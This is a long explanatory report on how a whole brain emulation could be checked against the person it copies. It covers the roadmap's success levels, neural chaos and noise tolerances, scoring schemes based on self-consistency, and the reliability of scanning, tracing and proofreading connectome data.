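# Verifying a Brain Copy: Whether It Behaves as the Person Would, and What Can Be Known of Its Experience

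## What a brain copy is, and what can be claimed for it

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. A laboratory would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a program that works as that brain did. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Only partial models exist, and the most complete are of worms, fish and flies. Anyone asking how to check a human copy therefore has to reason from those models and from philosophical argument.

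An example shows why checking a brain copy would matter. A woman agrees to a brain scan and dies. Later, a program made from the scan answers to her name, asks after her brother and advises him on what to do with the house. He has to decide whether to treat that advice as hers. A doctor might want to try a drug on the program before giving it to patients with her illness. Somebody will also have to decide whether switching the program off would harm it. In this report, the woman is the original and the program is the copy.

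A brain works mainly through neurons, cells that collect signals from other cells and fire a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the input is strong enough. The spike travels down a fibre to synapses, the junctions where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Learning changes which synapses exist and how strong they are, so a map of one person's synapses might capture something specific to that person.

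### From brain to program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary, divides brain emulation into three capabilities: scanning the brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a long survey of progress since the roadmap, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) add an earlier step, recording the activity of the living brain, because electron microscope images show little of the molecules that set how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. While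 the original is alive, researchers must also collect whatever they will need to know about her behaviour to check the copy later.

To build the model, programmers turn the traced neurons into equations. A simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations model the ion channels, the pores in the cell membrane whose opening and closing makes the neuron fire. Both kinds of model have parameters, which programmers take from recordings where they exist and infer where they don't. A brain needs senses to receive input and muscles to respond, so the copy also needs a robotic or simulated body, and perhaps a simulated world. If the copy gives a strange answer, the cause could be a mistraced fibre, a wrong equation or a poor body, and nobody could tell which from the answer alone.

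Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that the builders need little understanding of the brain as a whole, only a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This would make the copy easier to build but harder to inspect. To find out whether it has kept the woman's judgement about houses, people would have to compare it with her, because they couldn't tell from reading the program.

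### Emulation and simulation

A program can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, and the field has a pair of terms for this. A simulation matches a system's outputs, by whatever inner workings. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the causes that produced them. Sandberg and Bostrom make the difference exact in a footnote. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the original system at time $t$; for a brain, that is everything relevant about every neuron and synapse at that instant. An update rule $f$ combines the state with the current input $I$ to give the next state, and an output rule $g$ turns the state into something an onlooker can observe, such as speech:

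$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

The model has a state, an update rule and an output rule of its own:

$$X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), \qquad O(t) = G(X(t))$$

A model is a simulation if, when it starts within a small error $\varepsilon_2$ of the original's state and receives the same inputs, its outputs agree with the original's to within a tolerance. It is an emulation if, in addition, $F = f$, up to a relabelling of the state that loses no information, as when one program stores voltages in volts and another in millivolts. The extra condition excludes a model that resembles the original only because of a cleverly chosen $G$. (The footnote's wording applies the tolerance to the outputs, but its inequality, $|x(t) - X(t)| < \varepsilon_1$, applies it to the states, which is stricter.) Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, no model could meet the strict definition for long,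 and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer one in which the model's error stays below the brain's own noise.

One calculator might add by carrying digits, as a schoolchild does, while another looks up each answer in an enormous table. Both give the same answer for every sum in the table, but only the first emulates the child's arithmetic. The difference becomes visible when someone enters a sum that the table lacks.

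Anyone who claims to have emulated a brain must also say at what level of detail the causes match. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from broad information-processing modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap tended to favor levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to the concentrations of chemicals in small compartments of each cell. The poll only recorded opinion, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail among the field's central open questions. Emulation depends on what the roadmap calls scale separation, the assumption that below some level, finer detail doesn't affect what happens above. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

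The 2025 survey illustrates the difference with a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than would be needed to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would access the actual trace of the memory or report that there was none.

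The example illustrates the concepts well but is less useful as a guide to testing. Developers can train a language model to admit ignorance, so "I don't remember" proves little. People also misremember their childhoods, and a faithful copy would repeat the original's mistakes along with her memories. The tester also needs a source other than the diary to know what really happened. But the example does show why fluent conversation in a familiar voice is weak evidence of an emulation, because a program trained on a person's words, without a brain scan, is built to produce it. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, expects such imitations to improve with every addition to the records.

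Even a model trained on brain data can be a simulation under the definitions above. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The project uses magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen. Neither resolves individual neurons and their synapses. The resulting "digital twin" might predict brain signals well and be very useful, but it would be a simulation because it would have learned those signals from outside, with no connectome to determine its inner causes.

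### The success levels, and three claims

"It works" can mean many things when said of a copy. The 2008 roadmap sorts them into a ladder of success criteria.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each scanned object has a counterpart in the model |
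| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the basic activity normal for the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, and closer to it than any other brain's; most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a social role, such as a job; at the limit, people who knew the original cannot tell the two apart |
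| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective mental states of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The copy truly is a continuation of the original mind |

Levels 1a to 2 are raw material, which Sandberg and Bostrom do not count as emulation. For someone deciding whether to rely on a running copy, most of the remaining levels can be grouped into three claims: that it works like a human brain (levels 3 and 4), that it behaves like this person (level 5 and the strict end of 6a), and that it has this person's experience (6b). Experience here means what it is like to see, feel or think something.

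Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A program might sleep, wake and learn as human brains do without resembling any particular person. An imitation trained on the woman's letters and recordings might fool her friends while working nothing like a brain. Level 5 is easier to meet than its name suggests because it is comparative. A copy could be more like her than any other brain is and still get a good deal about her wrong. Which claim matters depends on the use. The doctor with the drug needs only a copy that works like a human brain and has the illness. The brother needs one that behaves like his sister. Anyone thinking of switching the program off needs to know first whether the copy has any experience, and then whether that experience is hers.

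The technical literature covers the three unevenly. Sandberg and Bostrom included levels 6a to 6c for completeness but declined to examine them, calling them poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They added that it is not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve the higher levels. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality, although one of their tables includes a scale for personality traits. Caution is not the only reason for the line. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, nothing up to and including level 6a needs a strong metaphysical assumption, but level 6b needs at least one, multiple realizability, which holds that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, such as silicon and cells.

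Level 6c, whether the copy is the same person, is a separate question that no test of the copy could answer. Suppose a laboratory runs two copies from one scan, and both work like a human brain, behave like the woman, and have experience just like hers. The copies would get the same result on every measurement, but there would be two of them where there was one woman. Whether either of them is her, or both somehow continue her, depends on what makes anyone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that even when they agree about every measurement. Sandberg and Bostrom have a similar reservation about a perfect material duplicate of a brain, which they think would meet every criterion on the ladder except, possibly, this one. The brother can leave the question open and still find out whether the advice is what his sister would have given.

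### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a computer model by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking that those equations are the right ones for the thing modelled. In the notation of the roadmap's footnote, verification establishes that the running code computes $F$, and validation establishes that $F$ is close enough to $f$. In ordinary speech, "verifying" a copy covers both.

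Verification does not require comparing the model with a brain. A programmer can halve the time step and check whether the spike times change, or run the same network on two simulators and compare the results. A model can pass these checks and still represent the person inaccurately. If the woman's neurons responded to a chemical signal that the equations omit, solving the equations to ten decimal places would not account for that signal.

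Validation needs something to compare the model with, and the proposals differ in what they could show. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. This would show which details matter in the model, but checking the gold standard against the brain would still require measurements from a brain. They also suggest generating an artificial network with known wiring, cutting it into virtual slices and seeing whether the reconstruction software recovers it. This would test only the scanning stage. In 2008 they described neuroscience as in an early "debugging" phase, with most checks made by replication or when something looked odd. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found that the field still had no standard evaluation criteria. They ask for "verification frameworks" (validation, in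 engineers' terms) that test behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference as well as predictions of neural activity.

### Where the field stands

The same authors set a floor, the "minimal brain emulation", below which they would not call a model an emulation at all. It needs:

- a complete connectome with verified synapses
- neurons for roughly the whole body
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells other than neurons
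- connections that grow and disappear as they do in life
- neurons modelled in several compartments instead of as single points
- interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole populations of neurons respond
- a time resolution of microseconds or finer

This is more a working definition than an agreed standard. In the guide, Schons, who led the survey, asks only for milliseconds and adds a virtual body. Meeting the minimum would not in itself make a model accurate. Fidelity, meaning how closely a model's predictions match the biological reference, is treated as a separate quantity to measure afterwards.

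No model has reached it. The survey rated existing models on ten dimensions. None scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every model. Nothing since has clearly changed that. Carboncopies' *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* flatly rejects the claim, made in viral posts in 2026, that a fruit fly had been uploaded.

Maps have come furthest. Researchers published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, that of the fruit fly larva in 2023 and that of an adult female fly's brain in 2024. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) added a male fly's brain and nerve cord. At 166,700 neurons, it is the largest whole-brain connectome so far, and it took 44 person-years of labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome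 of male fly central nervous system*. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* project has a draft connectome of a larval zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons, along with recordings of activity in the same animal, but proofreading is unfinished. The largest dense reconstruction in mice that Zanichelli and colleagues report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest they report in humans is a similar volume, less than a millionth of the brain, in which people had fully proofread 104 neurons.

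Recordings of brain activity lag behind, and no one has yet recorded the whole brain of any animal at the level of single cells. The best coverage Schons gives is about 80% of neurons in larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm, 2% in the mouse, 1% in the fly and close to none in humans. Most of these recordings track calcium, which is too slow to show every spike. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *High speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across brain*, from August 2026, describes a microscope that scans a zebrafish larva's brain for voltage 200 times a second, fast enough to catch single spikes, though only about a quarter of the neurons gave acceptable signals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in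 Seattle, reported scientists' estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly could be three to eight years away, and a human one probably a few decades.

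## How close a copy must come when the person never acts the same way twice

Suppose a laboratory had all the data that today's models lack and built a flawless copy of the woman. Her brother asks the copy whether to sell the house, and it advises him to keep it. The woman herself might have told him to sell that same morning. That wouldn't prove the copy faulty, because she might also have given him a different answer if he had asked again after lunch. An exact match therefore can't be the standard. Setting a better one requires some idea of why brains vary and how far a small disturbance can spread.

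### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded the voltage inside single neurons in living rats' barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers. They found that when one neuron fires an extra spike, the neurons it connects to fire about 28 additional spikes in total. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 at the next step and about 22,000 at the one after. Inhibitory neurons limit the total, but the pattern of spikes still differs from the one that would have occurred. The team calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the message lies in how many spikes neurons fire rather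 than exactly when. If so, a copy could get the timing of most individual spikes wrong and still carry the same message.

Later experiments found that one neuron can affect its neighbours, but differed on whether the neighbours fire more or less. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to drive single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, typically adding between one and seven spikes. About 15% of the nearby neurons they recorded fired more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1% fired less. Allowing for the cells they couldn't see, they estimate that one neuron raised the firing of more than 450 others. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, found a slight average decrease in firing, but this was a pilot study with 17 stimulated neurons in two anaesthetised rats.

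In the mice, the effect faded soon after the light went off. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because the measurement averages 100 or more trials. If a disturbance pushes activity in a different direction each time, the changes cancel in the average even if activity didn't return to its old course in any single trial.

A disturbance this small occasionally affects behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which Houweling and Brecht stimulated single neurons in the barrel cortex of rats. The rats were awake, with their heads held still, and had learned to report electrical stimulation by breaking an infrared beam with the tongue (*What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement*). According to Knauer and Stüttgen, about 14 spikes in a single neuron produced a response in about 5% of trials. So one neuron can sometimes change a decision, at least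 in an animal trained to notice such signals, but usually it doesn't. The effect also depends on where the neuron is. When Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex, the rats responded no more often than they did without stimulation. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, trained mice began to notice when about 14 neurons fired together, and their performance was close to its best at about 37.

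### Why two faithful copies part

A system is chaotic when even the smallest difference between two starting states grows until the courses that follow have nothing particular in common. Chaos doesn't require randomness or great complexity. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a network of three neurons can be chaotic.

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) in effect tested two perfect copies. They simulated a small piece of the rat's touch cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's complete state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that determine, for example, whether a synapse releases its transmitter when a spike arrives. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed by more than half as much as they do between two unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the team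 could no longer detect that the two runs had started from the same state.

They then gave both runs the same random numbers and added a single spike to one. The runs still diverged, but more slowly. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond eventually made them diverge too. But when the team replayed recorded spikes into each neuron, so that its output could no longer affect the others, an extra spike caused only a brief disturbance. The amplification therefore comes from feedback within the network.

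Both runs used the same equations and started from the same state, and no copy will match a person that closely. Two copies of the woman would therefore diverge from each other, and from the course she would have taken, within a second of being switched on. A developer could hide this by fixing the random numbers, since two runs with the same numbers and the same input stay identical. This would make the copy look perfectly consistent, so anyone testing it should vary the random numbers.

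Some of the model's activity stayed orderly despite the divergence. For most neurons, the number of spikes per second varied much less than it would if they fired purely at random. When weak signals arrived from the thalamus, as they do when something touches a whisker, neurons briefly fired at times that were reliable to within a millisecond. This complicates the case for a pure rate code. A copy may need to reproduce spike times precisely when the senses are driving the brain, even if it can get them wrong when the brain is idle.

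### An error smaller than the brain's own noise

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, a copy must follow a course "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". The copy may do something the person didn't do, provided the person might have done it if random events in the brain had gone differently. They apply the same test to two copies of one person, which may differ from each other within the range of what that person might have done.

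How much room this leaves depends on how noisy brains are, and some of the apparent noise comes from things experimenters failed to track. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice while closely tracking the whiskers they moved against an object. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief windows just after a touch. From one touch to the next, the responses varied less than a random process would produce, often as little as is theoretically possible. A laboratory that ignored the whiskers would have mistaken much of the variation for noise and set its tolerance too high. With the woman, testers would have to note how she had slept and who was in the room, and put the copy in similar conditions.

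There is also a gap in the standard itself. Noise pushes a neuron one way and then the other, whereas a wrong parameter, such as a synapse that the model makes slightly too strong, pushes the same way every time. Suppose that errors simply add up and nothing corrects them. After $n$ steps, random noise of typical size $\sigma$ per step has moved the system by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and a steady error of size $b$ has moved it by $bn$. The steady error overtakes the noise when

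$$n > \left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

A steady error one tenth the size of the noise at each step would match the accumulated noise after only 100 steps. A model can therefore meet the standard at every instant and still drift somewhere the original would never have gone. A better requirement is that the accumulated error stay below the accumulated noise for as long as people intend to rely on the copy.

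### Scale separation

Counting some fine details as noise assumes that the brain has the scale separation emulation depends on. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Physicists can predict how its beam grows and decays without tracking the atoms inside, because the atoms act on such a different scale. Turbulence in a fluid lacks this separation. Small eddies affect large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones exactly without simulating everything down to the smallest.

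A brain copy might be able to replace the chemistry of each synapse with a rule for how the synapse passes on signals and changes strength. If that leaves out too much, the copy might instead model the chemistry using concentrations of molecules, without tracking each molecule.

A few molecules can determine whether a synapse releases its transmitter, the release can determine whether a neuron fires, and one spike can alter all that follows. Despite this chaos, a modeller doesn't need to reproduce each molecular accident if random draws with the right odds have the same effect. Nolte and colleagues built their model on this principle, matching each source of noise to the variability that experimenters had measured. Sandberg and Bostrom expect random draws to work unless the noise contains "hidden variables", meaning structure that looks like chance but affects what the brain does. They knew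 of no evidence for such structure.

If scale separation failed at the level of neurons and synapses but held at a finer level, laboratories would have to scan and model that finer detail. If it failed at every level, any model would leave out finer-scale influences that kept altering the activity it was supposed to reproduce. Programmers could then build useful simulations of particular brain processes, but not an emulation.

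Simplifying a "gold standard" model step by step would test for scale separation. Because individual runs diverge even when the model is unchanged, modellers would need to do many runs at each level of detail and compare the spread of results.

### Whether small errors compound

The philosopher Corry Shores takes the most pessimistic view in *Misbehaving Machines* (2011). Shores cites findings that the brain's irregularities follow a pattern called 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild", meaning that extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve and each event continues to influence later ones at unpredictable intervals. Shores therefore infers that a copy and its original "could even veer off wildly" until the copy was a different person.

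A 1/f pattern describes how variation divides between slow and fast fluctuations. It doesn't by itself imply that the fluctuations have no limit, and there is a limit to how fast neurons can fire. The woman also lived with this noise all her life and remained recognisable to her brother, so something in her brain must have limited its effects. If the scan captured that, the effects would be limited in the copy too.

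Shores's own example, a casino slot machine, suggests a better way to think about the problem. A duplicate that paid out on the same pulls as the original would be useless for gambling, because anyone could use one machine to predict the other. A good duplicate has the same odds as the original, but its payouts are independent. An inspector could check this by pulling both handles many times and comparing how often each machine pays out.

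Other people expect the brain's feedback to correct a copy's errors. One version of the argument, raised in online discussion of emulation, leaves hardly any middle ground. If the model of each neuron is too crude, errors compound and the copy becomes visibly inhuman within minutes, but with a good enough model, feedback suppresses the errors and nobody can tell the copy from the original. Cortex does seem able to combine sensitivity with stability, and *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* explores one mechanism, in which excitation spreads fast enough for an animal to notice a small stimulus before inhibition shuts the excitation down.

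Feedback can correct one kind of error and leave another uncorrected. The review *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* explains this for circuits that oscillate. Activity knocked away from the rhythm returns to it, but shifts in timing remain and accumulate. Similarly, a pendulum clock that is nudged soon swings as widely as before but stays a fraction of a second ahead or behind. A copy could likewise be stable and sensible but always slightly different from the person, like someone who is tired or has had a drink. This kind of error is the hardest to detect, because nothing about the copy looks broken.

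The simulation by Nolte and colleagues settles part of the dispute. Runs of the same network diverged quickly, but the difference between them stopped growing once it matched the difference between unrelated runs. However, both runs had the same parameters, so the result doesn't show what a wrong parameter would do. It also covers only about a second of activity. Over weeks, learning could make passing differences last by changing the synapses.

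A more decisive experiment would put small, known errors into a model, leave its learning switched on, and compare long runs of it with many runs of the unaltered model. If the difference between altered and unaltered runs kept growing beyond the variation among the unaltered runs, the errors would be compounding. If the difference levelled off at that variation, feedback would be containing the errors. If it levelled off above that, the altered model would be stable but inaccurate. Researchers could make the same comparison between an emulation of an animal and repeated recordings of the original animal.

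### Measuring the copy against the person's own repeats

The slot-machine inspector's method also works for people, but it is harder to apply because a person, unlike a model, can't be restarted from a saved state. The nearest substitute is to ask her the same questions again some weeks later. If she remembers her first answers, she will seem more consistent than she is, and if she has changed her mind since then, she will seem less consistent than she is.

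Counting how often a copy gives the same answer as the person can mislead when the person's answers vary by chance. Suppose that when her brother asks about the house, the woman says "sell" 70% of the time and "keep" 30%, at random. A perfect copy has the same odds, but its answers vary independently of hers, so the two match only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). A crude copy that always says "sell" matches her 70% of the time, so it scores higher than the perfect one. A tester could tell which copy is better by running each many times and comparing its distribution of answers with hers. The perfect copy would say "sell" about 70% of the time, as she does, and the crude one 100%.

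Distributions are harder to get across a long questionnaire that the original answered only twice. There, a tester can divide the copy's agreement with her by her self-consistency, as studies of models of real people already do:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{copy's agreement with the original}}{\text{original's agreement with herself}}$$

A score of 1 means that the copy matches her as often as she matches herself. A score above 1 is a warning that the copy is more predictable than she is. The copy that always says "sell," for example, would score $0.70 / 0.58 \approx 1.2$.

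The normalised score has a weakness of its own, which is that people resemble one another. Anyone of the woman's age and background would give many of the same answers. A second figure corrects for this by starting the scale at a similar stranger:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{copy} - \text{stranger}}{\text{self} - \text{stranger}}$$

In an invented example, a woman answers the same questions twice and repeats 80% of her first answers. Her copy matches 72% of those first answers, and a similar stranger matches 60%.

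| Who answers | Matches her answers | Normalised score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman again | 80% | 1.00 | 100% |
| The copy | 72% | 0.90 | 60% |
| A similar stranger | 60% | 0.75 | 0% |

A stranger scores 0.75 without any scan, so the copy's 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds. The copy has gained 12 of the 20 percentage points that separate a stranger from the woman herself. Level 5 of the roadmap's ladder compares the copy with every other brain, so strictly the tester should make the test harder by replacing the stranger with the most similar person available, perhaps a sister.

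The second figure isn't enough alone, because it doesn't show how often the copy is wrong. Suppose that on a different questionnaire a stranger matches only 20% of the woman's answers and the copy matches 56%, while she still repeats 80% of them herself. The copy has again closed 60% of the gap, but its normalised score is 0.70 and it gets nearly half the answers wrong.

The second figure is also less certain. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of the copy's 72% is about 4.5 percentage points. Dividing by the 20-point gap raises this to about 22 points, so a true value of 40% or 80% would be consistent with the result. With 1,000 questions the standard error falls to about 7 points, not counting errors in the other two measurements.

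### How much error each use can bear

Someone who wants the copy for company can tolerate many wrong answers, since people often forget things and contradict themselves. A stranger can't offer the original person's manner and particular opinions, so the user should look mainly at how much of the gap between a stranger and that person the copy closes. A small, steady change in temperament might bother the user more than a dozen mistakes about dates.

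Expert advice needs a different test. Suppose the woman was a structural engineer. Any competent engineer would agree with her on most questions about beams, so the gap between her and a suitable stranger may be too small to measure. Her clients need to know whether the copy's advice is correct, which can be tested with problems whose answers are known, including rare and dangerous ones. If the copy's normalised score is lower because it disagrees with her where she was wrong, her clients are no worse off.

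A copy must be most accurate when it makes a binding decision, such as consenting to an operation or to the sale of the house, because the decision is made once and may be irreversible. An average over hundreds of questions can hide poor agreement on the few that resemble this one, so testers should score those separately. They should also ask the copy the same question many times, with different random numbers. If the answers split, the answer from any single run depends largely on chance, even if the copy is faithful. The woman's own answer might also have depended on chance, and then her brother would be wrong to treat either answer as her settled wish.

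## Checking the scan

A copy can hold only what the scan recorded. If the woman's copy knows nothing about a summer she spent in Lisbon, she may have forgotten it, the memory may have decayed in the hours after her death, or the software may have failed to trace some of the fibres that held it. Questioning the copy can't show which of these happened, so someone has to check the tissue, the images and the map.

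### Getting the brain into fixative

Brain cells start to break down when blood stops flowing. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of later revival. It asked how long the brain's wiring stays readable if cooling begins within minutes. Most respondents thought the chance that the wiring is permanently unreadable reaches 50% somewhere between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops. Their answers are hard to use because the question describes the loss inconsistently, in one place as fewer than 95% of synapses remaining traceable and in another as 95% having become untraceable.

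Laboratories can do much better with animals, because they control the moment of death. According to Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation*, Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy won a prize in 2018 for preserving a large mammal's brain with its synaptic connections intact. Their method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the brain very quickly with glutaraldehyde, which locks its proteins in place, and then stores it at very low temperature. The prize required structure that an electron microscope could trace, but not evidence that any memory had survived.

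Fixation also loses information. It stops all activity and lets the differences in ion concentration across cell membranes fade, so modellers have to take those values from living tissue. Some studies have found that aldehyde fixatives distort fine structure more than freezing does, while others have found little difference.

Cooling may remove synapses in a way that is harder to notice. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites a finding that mature neurons in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, lose dendritic spines in the cold and regrow them in the same places when the tissue warms up. These spines are the tiny bumps where many of a neuron's synapses sit. A scan of a chilled brain might therefore lack synapses that the living person would have recovered, yet show no visible damage. A checker could compare the scan's spine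 density with that of samples surgeons removed from other patients at body temperature.

### Cutting, imaging and tracing

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and a typical section is 30 to 100 nanometres thick. If a technician loses a section, the gap is easy to see, but it is hard to tell which fibre on one side continues which fibre on the other. Poor alignment between neighbouring images causes the same problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best software has cut real misalignments to as few as 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate, an axon running straight through 1 millimetre of tissue, which takes 50,000 images at 20 nanometres each, would meet about 30 misaligned pairs.

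Tracing has to be almost perfect for the same reason. If the software has a chance $p$ of losing the axon at each image, the chance of following it for the whole millimetre is

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-p)^{50{,}000}$$

Software that makes an average of one error per 50,000 images has only a 37% chance of tracing an axon through 50,000 images without a mistake. The chance rises to 95% if the software errs once in a million images. Longer axons cross more images, so tracing them as reliably requires an even lower error rate, and some run from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

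Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, which would remove real connections from the copy. A merge error joins parts of different neurons, which would add false ones. Splits leave orphan fragments that lead to no cell body, so a checker can count the synapses on them and estimate how much of the wiring is missing. A merge is obvious if the resulting neuron has two cell bodies, but if the software has attached a stray length of axon to the wrong cell, the result can look normal.

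Human tissue lags furthest behind in the proofreading that corrects these mistakes. The largest finely imaged sample is 1.05 cubic millimetres of temporal cortex from an operation for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, so the 104 cells that people have fully proofread make up only 0.65%. Zanichelli and colleagues give the sample's share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the share is

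$$\frac{1.05}{1{,}200{,}000} \approx 0.00009\%$$

The first figure is therefore roughly right, and the second is almost 90 times too small.

Each of those cells took a proofreader more than 3.5 hours. At that pace, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. Google's automated proofreader, PATHFINDER, speeds up the work 84-fold on high-quality images, but the job would still take nearly 2 million working years. Software will therefore have to do almost all the checking, with people inspecting samples. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that PATHFINDER was trained on thousands of human-verified neurons and scores how biologically plausible each proposed repair looks. Such a tool may do worst on neurons unlike those it was trained on, so human checkers should look hardest at unusual cells.

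### What electron microscopes leave out

Electron microscopes reveal little chemistry, so the map does not show the receptors at each synapse, or each neuron's ion channels and sensitivity to neuromodulators. Two synapses of the same size can therefore look alike but have quite different effects. Gap junctions, which connect some cells electrically, are only about 2 nanometres across and are also hard to detect.

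Expansion microscopy is meant to supply the missing chemistry. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, routinely to between 4 and 16 times its original width, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that were too small before. They then add antibodies that stick to particular proteins and glow in different colours. In mouse brain, a version called LICONN resolved details about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, and tracing was about as accurate as with electron microscopy. The same images showed which synapses excite and which inhibit, as well as gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell.

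LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain, although Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slowness more to the microscope than to the method and expect faster optics to help. The number of labels is also small. On a *Brain Inspired* podcast panel, Andrew Payne of the research organisation E11 Bio described reading 24 proteins in one sample (*BI 227 Decoding Memories*, 2025), but the brain's neuromodulatory signals alone number in the hundreds.

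One shortcut is to train a program to use the shapes of the cells to predict where the labels would appear. The LICONN paper reports doing this for several synaptic proteins, with high accuracy on images the program hadn't seen. But the program predicts what is usual for a synapse of that shape. If the woman had unusual receptors, perhaps after years on a medication, it could predict ordinary ones instead. A laboratory could test for this by labelling a few blocks of her tissue and comparing the results with the predictions.

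E11 Bio is also developing protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of proteins so that software can match the neuron's fragments even across a missing section. This would make lost sections much less serious. But researchers deliver the barcodes with viruses while the animal is alive, so the woman would have needed the treatment before she died. The best injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

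The builders will have to fill in whatever the scan lacks with data from other brains. For this reason, Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, with data from many individuals and no particular person's memories. A patched copy might also seem healthy even if much of what was specific to the woman was lost, so the builders should record which values came from her tissue and which came from other brains.

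### An error budget

A human brain has at least $10^{14}$ synapses. If the scan misses 1% of them, the copy lacks

$$0.01 \times 10^{14} = 10^{12}$$

synapses, or a trillion. Whether this matters depends largely on where they were.

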